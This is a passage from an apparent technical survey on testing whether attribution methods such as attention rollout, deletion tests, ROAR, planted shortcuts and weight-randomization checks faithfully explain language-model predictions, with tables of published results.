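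Here $W^{(l)}$ is the matrix of average attention weights in layer $l$, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output position, then adds the results for all paths.

Suppose a made-up model with two layers reads "not bad" and makes its prediction at the second position:

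1. In the first layer, the position of "not" gives weights of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad". The position of "bad" gives 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to "bad".
2. In the second layer, the position of "bad" gives 0.1 to the first position and 0.9 to its own. A heatmap of this layer would show "bad" as nine times as important as "not".
3. After the adjustment for residual connections, the first layer's rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the second layer's row for "bad" is (0.05, 0.95).
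4. The rollout score of "not" is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.42, and that of "bad" is 0.58.

Rollout recovers much of the influence of "not", which had moved into the second position during the first layer.

On 2,000 test sentences, Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown" marker. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. It was 0.70 for attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token to the output. However, the raw weights in the first layer, before much mixing, already had a correlation of 0.69. For a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, all three methods had correlations with gradients of 0.14 or lower.

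Rollout also leaves out much of the network. Like a heatmap of raw attention, it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that the normalization and feed-forward layers also transform the representations, and interprets rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states develop. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so attention accumulates on the first tokens and biases rollout towards them.

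### Attention scores on Llama models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the effect of moving attention in several Llama models. They increased the attention to function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, by 16 to 24 percent. This had no effect on the predictions of Llama-3.2-1B, although replacing such tokens in the text did reduce the probability of the right word. They concluded that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

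That agrees with the LSTM results, but the evidence is thin. The Llama experiments used only two random seeds. The increase in attention was confirmed only for tokens five positions back, but the reported predictions depended on tokens 40 to 90 positions back.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attention as a source of attribution scores in a comparison of nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They hid tokens at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and adjusted the scores so that every method hid the same expected share of the text. On sufficiency, scored here so that higher is better, the last layer's attention weights averaged 0.493 and 0.461 on the two models, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores and 0.505 and 0.467 for the best method. On comprehensiveness,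 attention did about the same as random scores, with 0.768 and 0.507 against 0.779 and 0.499.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. It multiplies an attention-based weight for each token by a gradient-based estimate of how much the attended vector matters, much like the product that worked well for Serrano and Smith. The extra factor didn't help sufficiency, though, which was slightly lower than for raw attention.

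Attention did better in a comparison from *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026). A language model's logit for a possible next token is the dot product of the last hidden state with a vector for that token. The paper's method, LTP, carries this vector backwards through the network, one layer at a time, to find the direction at each input position that would raise the logit. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that reaches its position.

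At each attention head, LTP sends half of the vector back through the content that the head moved and half through the calculation of the attention weights. It therefore includes both what a head copied and why it copied from that position. It takes one forward and one backward pass. On a set of questions about text passages, LTP took 129 seconds, while a method that intervenes on components one at a time took about 90 minutes.

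To compare methods, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of some tokens with zeros. They rated each method by how much probability the right answer kept when only the highest-scoring tokens remained, minus how much it kept when those tokens were missing. A higher rating is better.

| Method | Llama 3.1: facts | Llama 3.1: passages | Llama 3.1: film reviews | Llama 2: facts | Llama 2: passages | Llama 2: film reviews |
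|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 | 32.4 | 26.3 |
| Attention, average of layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 | 19.1 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 4.7 | −27.8 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.3 | −1.2 |

LTP came first in five of the six columns. Jantsch and colleagues write that it is consistently the most faithful, but average attention beat it on film reviews with Llama 2. Average attention also beat integrated gradients in all six columns, which seems to count against Bastings and Filippova's argument that developers should prefer saliency methods. Rollout did worse than random scores in three columns, which is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's warning about the first tokens.

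Attention did best on passages, where the model can copy a one- or two-word answer from the text. With Llama 3.1, it was much less useful on film reviews, where many words contribute to the verdict. Jantsch and colleagues also varied how much of LTP's score came from content and how much from controls such as the attention weights. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, the total was 38.3 with an equal split, 27.4 with content alone and 6.5 with the controls alone. The weights therefore added useful information to the content but did poorly on their own.

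All of these totals depend on how a language model behaves when many of its input embeddings are zero, which never happens in normal use. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results. A method could rank highly because it finds the tokens the model used, or because it finds the ones whose absence disrupts the model most.

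## What deleting tokens can and cannot prove

Much of the evidence about attention and other attribution methods comes from deleting tokens and running the model again. If the tokens with the highest attribution scores led the model to its answer, the model should be less confident without them. The result also depends on how many tokens the researcher removes, what replaces them, and whether the model has processed text with missing words before.

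### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues included two such measures in ERASER. Let $r$ be the rationale for a text $x$, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. For the class $c$ that the model predicted,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.40 without the rationale and 0.90 with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that deleting the rationale lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency is good because it means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full review. Either measure is negative when the deletion raises the probability.

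Length has to be controlled. A "rationale" consisting of the whole review has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness too, but it explains nothing. To compare heatmaps, DeYoung and colleagues therefore cut every ranking at the same points. One option is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The other is to use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the results. In a made-up example, the falls in probability might look like this:

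| Tokens removed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

A deletion curve plots the model's confidence, or its accuracy over many texts, against the share of tokens removed. A good ranking makes the curve drop early. The random row is an essential comparison because deleting half of a review does damage whichever half it is. Here random deletion causes more than half of the fall at the 50 percent mark, so only the difference between the rows is evidence for the ranking.

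DeYoung and colleagues ran this comparison on all seven datasets. These are the results for the five where they used BERT, with comprehensiveness first in each cell and sufficiency second:

| Dataset | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.11 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.33 |
| FEVER | 0.21, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| MultiRC | 0.21, −0.08 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.08 |
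| CoS-E | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.08, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.22 |
| e-SNLI | 0.44, 0.39 | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.11, 0.58 | 0.08, 0.49 |

LIME was best on both measures for all five datasets. Attention was clearly better than random for film reviews, but elsewhere its comprehensiveness was barely above random, and on e-SNLI its top tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones did. On the two datasets with very long texts, the classifiers were poor and no method reached a comprehensiveness above 0.05. A deletion test can't separate good rankings from bad ones if the model's output hardly changes under any of them.

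### A sentence with holes in it

Deleting "waste" and "time" from "What a waste of time" leaves "What a of", which does not appear as a sentence in a classifier's training data. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the input. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90 percent of each image with a constant colour cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the damage being unfamiliar.

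The same thing happens with text. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained the transformer RoBERTa on classification tasks in the usual way, then masked every token in the input. The model did worse than always guessing the most common class, even though RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in masked tokens.

Comparing a method with random deletion removes only part of this problem. The comparison accounts for how the model reacts to gaps in general, but a sentence without its main verb may be less like the model's training data than one without "the". A method could beat random deletion by finding the words whose removal is most disruptive.

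Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the usual objection was poorly stated. A fixed model's confidence fell because somebody changed the input, and asking how it would have reacted if text with missing words were familiar means asking about a model with different training. Their own objection builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's point about what readers infer. People expect a heatmap to show how the model learned to treat words as evidence, but a model's reaction to unfamiliar input also depends on things it didn't learn from data, such as the random numbers its training started from. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words by sentiment. If a researcher masks the word, every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which was never in the training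 data.

How the researcher removes a token also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. They took a smaller loss as a sign that the input was less strange. The best methods were replacing the token with a mask token and blocking the model's attention to its position. On sentences from film reviews, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did. Averaging over substitutes proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, since the resulting texts should look the most natural. But accuracy may be misleading here, because a fluent substitute can reverse the meaning of a review, and the classifier is then right to change its answer.

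### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every part of every input, in both the training data and the test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Compare their accuracy on the altered test data with that of models trained after random removal.

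The new models were trained on inputs with gaps, so a fall in accuracy should mean useful information is missing. In the image experiments, gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heatmap did much better.

The heatmaps explain one model, but ROAR tests them with another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy falls, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. That doesn't show that the original model used them. Suppose a classifier relies on "time" in a set of reviews that also contain "waste". A correct heatmap shades "time". When "time" is removed, a new classifier learns from "waste" instead, so accuracy stays the same and the correct heatmap fails the test. ROAR measures what a model could learn from the remaining words, so it doesn't measure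 responsibility, which concerns what one model did with all of them.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text and addressed part of this problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" and "movie" highest, ordinary ROAR masks both, but the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. Their recursive version recomputes the scores after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on "liked", and a good method will rank that word highly.

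They summarized each deletion curve as the area between it and the random curve, divided by the largest area possible. A result of 100 percent means that performance dropped to its fully masked level at once, and a negative result means that the method did worse than random. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
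|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 (questions about short stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients ranked first for RoBERTa on SNLI but did worse than random for the LSTM on the same data, and it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Attention, which did badly in ERASER, was among the best methods for the LSTM on most datasets. The two attention results needn't conflict, because the models and tests differ.

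Masking tokens before retraining can also leak the label. If a method correctly marks "bad" as evidence for a negative verdict, the researcher masks "bad" in the negative reviews and leaves it in the positive ones. A new model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at one point as more text was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attributed to this kind of leak. They consider the error conservative because it can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

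ROAR is also limited because it tracks accuracy. Removing the words that led a model to a wrong answer would raise accuracy, so Madsen and colleagues computed the scores for the correct class, whatever the model had predicted. The test therefore doesn't check the scores for the model's actual prediction, which a developer needs to understand why the model got a review wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results for image heatmaps.

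### Training the model on gapped text from the start

A researcher can avoid both the strange input and the second model by including gapped text in the original training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text, with the same label and at least half of its tokens hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on gapped text by up to 22.9 points. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked tokens in half the texts of each training batch, choosing a new masking rate between 0 and 100 percent for each text. Their RoBERTa models lost no accuracy on average across 16 datasets.

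A model trained on texts with random gaps may still not cope with the gaps in a deletion test, which fall on words that seemed important. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore compared the model's internal vectors for texts missing those words with its vectors for randomly masked texts. With few exceptions, a statistical test found no sign that the texts missing important words were out of distribution, whereas ordinary models passed the test only on some datasets. Madsen and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

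Training models on gapped text changes the scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues tried a crude search that generates random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.56 with ordinary models but only 0.32 with models trained on gapped text. On SNLI, the same change in training worsened its sufficiency from −0.02 to 0.15. They explain that in an ordinary model it is easier to find some set of gaps that pushes the confidence close to 0 or 1. The better scores with ordinary models were therefore probably due in part to the gaps themselves rather than to the importance of the deleted words.

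This solution works only for a developer willing to train and deploy the altered model. It can't validate a heatmap of a model already in use, because the extra training would produce a different model.

### Confident answers to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word and ranked the rest again, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example, a model reads a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question is reduced to the word "did", it gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As a rationale, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's 0.

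The average question shrank to 2.3 words. When people answered the shortened questions, their F1 score fell from 81 to 32. They preferred these questions to ones with the same number of words removed at random only 54 percent of the time.

One reply is that deletion correctly shows which words the model relies on, and the fault is in the model. The passage was left intact, and it mentions only one way Tesla used the money, so the model may hardly need the question. Feng and colleagues take this view of a passage about where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The question was about the Broncos, but "Broncos" was the first word their program removed. Leave-one-out scores would not highlight the word either, and that would be correct, because the model was not using it.

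This doesn't justify treating "did" as a rationale, though. If almost any remnant produces the same answer, a good sufficiency score doesn't show which one led to it. One can test this with little compute by running the model with an empty question and with random remnants of the same length. If they score as well as "did", the explanation should be that the question made little difference.

Deleting a word can also change how the remaining words rank in importance. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program removed one word that had seemed unimportant. A heatmap of the full question is therefore a poor guide to which words matter in a shorter version.

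Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about the shortened texts. Before this training, questions could be cut to an average of 2.3 words without changing the reading model's prediction. Afterwards the average was 5.0 words, and accuracy on full questions was slightly higher. Training on gapped text with the true labels should also make a model less certain about such text, because lower confidence leads to smaller errors when the remaining words are often uninformative. The worse sufficiency scores on SNLI fit this explanation.

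### When another word would have been enough

The toy classifier from earlier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "moving" and 0 otherwise. For "a superb and moving film", the rationale "superb" has a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect, but its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. The rationale "superb, moving" also has a sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is 1.

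The comprehensiveness score of zero is a fair result if the rationale is supposed to be necessary for the verdict, but irrelevant if the rationale is only supposed to be sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues drew this distinction.

The zero is harder to defend when the model used only one of the words. In the attention classifier from the last section, "superb" and "moving" each have a push of 3. Suppose all its attention is on "superb", so that "superb" supplies the whole logit and the probability of a positive verdict is 0.95. If a researcher blanks out "superb", the attention may shift to "moving", leaving the probability at 0.95.

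Huang and Chan describe a fixed-routing version of the test that would detect this. The model keeps the attention weights from the original run instead of recomputing them for the altered text. The attention then stays on the blank position, the logit falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50, so "superb" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45. This version comes closer to measuring what led to the prediction, but it puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to moving attention weights by hand.

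Another way to handle redundancy is to recompute the scores after each deletion, as recursive ROAR does. A method then gets credit for finding "moving" once "superb" is gone. But this tests the whole series of rankings, and a user normally sees only the first. A method could do well even if its first heatmap shades "superb" and leaves "moving" blank.

### Judging deletion by deletion

For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness equals the word's occlusion score, provided the researcher removes the word in the same way for both. Occlusion picks the word whose removal causes the largest fall in the predicted class's probability, so no other method can score higher on one-word rationales. LIME, which did well in ERASER, also calculates its scores from texts with words removed.

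In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's tests on sentences from film reviews, methods that use masking came out on top, as they had expected. They measured the area between each deletion curve and the random one:

| Method | Area, in percent |
|---|---|
| Beam search for the most damaging order | 56.4 |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 51.6 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 |
| Leave-one-out, without sign | 16.6 |
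| Integrated gradients, without sign | 13.7 |
| Gradient norm | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 |

Beam search had the clearest advantage, since it tries out masking orders and keeps those that do best on the test. But this circularity doesn't explain all the results in the table. Much of the difference comes from whether a method can distinguish words that support a verdict from words that oppose it. When leave-one-out ignored the sign of its scores, it lost two thirds of its lead over random and fell behind integrated gradients that kept the sign.

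Hase and colleagues' results make the worry about circularity more concrete. They allowed each method roughly the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Their random search, which keeps whatever scores best without using any theory of which words matter, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons. A high score from such a search is evidence that the search was thorough and, in an ordinary model, may also be evidence that it found an oddity like "did".

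If responsibility is defined as the effect of deletion, occlusion isn't cheating on the deletions it has already carried out, because it measures their effects directly. The test becomes informative when researchers use scores from one set of deletions to predict the effects of others. Occlusion can fail this test. In the toy review, its two scores of 0 don't predict the effect of deleting both words. Researchers can also look for evidence that doesn't involve deletion, for example by planting words that a model is known to depend on.

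### Leaving equal amounts of text

In a January 2026 paper, Huang and Chan found another way a method can score well without being right. They studied Zhao and Shan's "soft" versions of the two measures, which need no cut-off. For sufficiency, the program keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, blanks out the rest, and measures how far the model's output has moved. A higher result is better.

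A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21, and value zeroing kept 8. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, better than the best established method, which got 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

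They correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In a made-up example, one method scores five words 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 3.5. With $\alpha$ at about 3.9, the second method's scores become roughly 0.14, 0.14, 0.66, 0.14 and 0.42, so it also keeps 1.5 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

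With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models, as they should. But the methods did better than random scores only when they kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results offer little support for a rationale of a few words.

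Some of the averages also depend heavily on one dataset. Huang and Chan divide comprehensiveness by the effect of blanking out the whole text, and on BoolQ with Llama the results are far above 1, so a partly blank text affected the model more than an entirely blank one. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 there, and random scores reached 1.89. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind attention and value zeroing at 0.57. Attention looked no better than random scores over all five datasets, but it is ahead of them by 0.57 to 0.50 when BoolQ is excluded.

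### Faithful to which interventions?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, turns the lessons of these disputes into a definition. Madsen and colleagues there put the first of their two conditions from the opening section as a formula, which has to hold for every intervention in a stated family, with $\xi$ as the tolerance:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

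Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change observed after an intervention such as masking a token, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change predicted from the scores before running the model on the altered text. The model must also have been trained on that kind of intervention.

The toy review shows why the family has to be stated. If we treat the toy output as the logit and predict the effect of masking several words by adding their scores, the falls are:

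| Words masked | Observed | Predicted by occlusion | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "superb" and "moving" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, occlusion is faithful for masking single words but not for masking the pair, and the reverse is true of integrated gradients. Neither is faithful for a family that contains both kinds of masking.

Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the requirement about training. It is trained to restore masked tokens in texts with anything from none to all of their tokens masked, so it learns to treat a mask as the absence of information at that position. They score input tokens by integrated gradients, with masks as the baseline. The model has seen masks in training, but not the blends of word and mask along the path from baseline to input. Their four measures of interpretability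 all concern the model's internal concepts, and none compares the token scores with the effects of masking. The design supports the requirement about training, but they have not yet shown that the token scores are accurate.

Passing a deletion test is most informative when the model was trained on text with gaps and the random control left the same amount of text in place. It then shows that, for this model and these texts, masking the highlighted tokens together changes the output more than masking random ones, which is real evidence that the output depends on them as a group. It doesn't show that each highlighted token contributed, because a few strong ones can produce the effect. It also doesn't show that the other tokens played no part, because one of them may carry the same information as another token. If the model wasn't trained on text with gaps, an unknown part of the effect may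 also come from the gaps themselves.

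## Tests in which the responsible tokens are known

Researchers can set up a model or a text so that only a few known tokens could have decided the prediction, then check whether a method gives those tokens the highest attribution scores. A deletion test doesn't allow this check, because the researcher doesn't know which tokens the model used.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had in mind a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but not beyond it. Film-review classifiers, for example, can learn to largely ignore a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The protocol has six steps:

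1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest type, one of two invented tokens, #0 or #1, determines the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert shortcut tokens at random positions, and label each copy as the shortcut prescribes, whatever its original label was. Add these copies to the training data, and build a test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
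4. Verify that the first model gets nearly every text in the shortcut test set right and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with every method under study.
6. Count how many of the top $k$ tokens belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the shortcut's length. The average share is the method's precision.

The fourth step establishes which tokens are responsible. In the film-review data, about half of the copies have a label that contradicts the review, so a model must follow the shortcut to classify nearly all of them correctly. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7 percent accurate on these test sets, while those trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate. Planting the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

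Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is present. In the other, both #0 and #1 appear, and the first one determines the label. They also scattered single special tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the presence of one token would not reveal the label.

They tried all three shortcuts on LSTM and BERT classifiers, using two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. This was the precision on short sentences from film reviews:

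| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (unknown-word or mask baseline) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
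| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect at finding the responsible tokens, and gradient times input was poor. For the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, gradient times input did better than the gradient norm. A precision of about 0.5 on a pair suggests that a method found one token and missed the other. On the Wikipedia comments, finding both tokens of the context shortcut required going an average of 26 tokens down the LSTM's gradient norm ranking.

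Success on an easy shortcut also did not reliably predict success on harder ones. With the LSTM and full-length film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token but only 0.35 when it was a token in context.

Details that papers often leave out made as much difference as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm, precision fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. They think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who also averaged, had found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small gaps between methods may not be reliable.

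### Known passages and known subjects

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) instead arranged the evidence in the test texts. They split posts from 20 internet newsgroups into sentences, shuffled them, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a classifier choose a topic for each. If it chose Middle East politics, the evidence should be in the sentences from that newsgroup. An explanation method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from one of those sentences.

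Their second test used grammar. A model read the words before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, which should depend on the subject. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", a method had to rank "link" first. These are the shares of hits for LSTM models:

| Method | Hybrid documents | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
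| Occlusion of single words | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | 0.66 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME, runs the model on short stretches of up to six consecutive words. It did best on the hybrid-document test, but on the grammar test it was hardly better than always choosing the last word, because a six-word stretch often can't contain both the subject and everything up to the verb.

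The answer key in these tests is less reliable than in the shortcut protocol. Poerner and colleagues knew where each sentence came from, but not which sentence the classifier had used. A positive review may include a complaint, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it isn't the subject. They conceded that the absolute figures are unreliable but thought the comparisons were still valid. The comparisons are valid only if errors in the key affect all methods about equally, but a method that is good at finding unexpected evidence will lose more hits than others.

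An answer key made by people might have left out tokens that the classifier relies on. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

### Randomizing the model's weights

A weaker check doesn't require knowing which tokens are responsible. If a heatmap reflects what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. In a second check, they trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorize, and compared the heatmaps with those of models trained on the correct labels.

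Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps even when every weight was random. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any classifier. A text equivalent would shade the rarest words in a review. Its heatmaps might look sensible, but they would be the same for every classifier.

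Randomizing just the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmaps because both methods multiply by the input. Someone looking only at the pictures could have mistaken the random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

A method whose scores don't depend on a model's weights can't show what that model relied on, so failing this check is a good reason not to use the method for debugging. Passing proves very little, because a program that seeded a random number generator with the weights would also give completely different scores after randomization, and its scores would be meaningless.

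Later work has made failures harder to interpret too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity between heatmaps can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives the randomization.

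### Triggers and revealing examples in language models

Planted tokens can also test attribution methods on models that generate text. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B so that a trigger word anywhere in the prompt makes it produce one fixed token and nothing else. They measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the trigger. On a version trained to respond especially reliably, removing one token at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. Lee and colleagues suspect integrated gradients did badly because its path runs through points that don't correspond to any token.

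The perfect score for removal was almost guaranteed, since the trigger was the only word whose removal should stop the response. The large differences between the other methods are more informative. For a second version of the model, which responded less reliably, no method scored above 0.08. That could mean the methods failed or the trigger didn't fully control the output. The fourth step of the shortcut protocol is meant to rule out the second possibility.

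Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, made the evidence less conspicuous. They gave language models a series of worked examples, nearly all of which fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. A single example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so the right answer for "i" is "iii". They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on such tasks, kept only the correct answers, and checked whether each method ranked the revealing example first or among the top two. They accepted second place because the example reveals the rule only when compared with another.

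Erasing examples generally worked best, which Ye and colleagues call "somewhat obvious" because the model can't solve the task without the revealing example. The gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. But no method worked consistently across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value given in the prompt. Gradient-based methods also tended to do worse on larger models, which is discouraging for their use on current systems. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also uses planted facts, but to test methods that trace a model's answers to its training documents.

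### Models built from a known program

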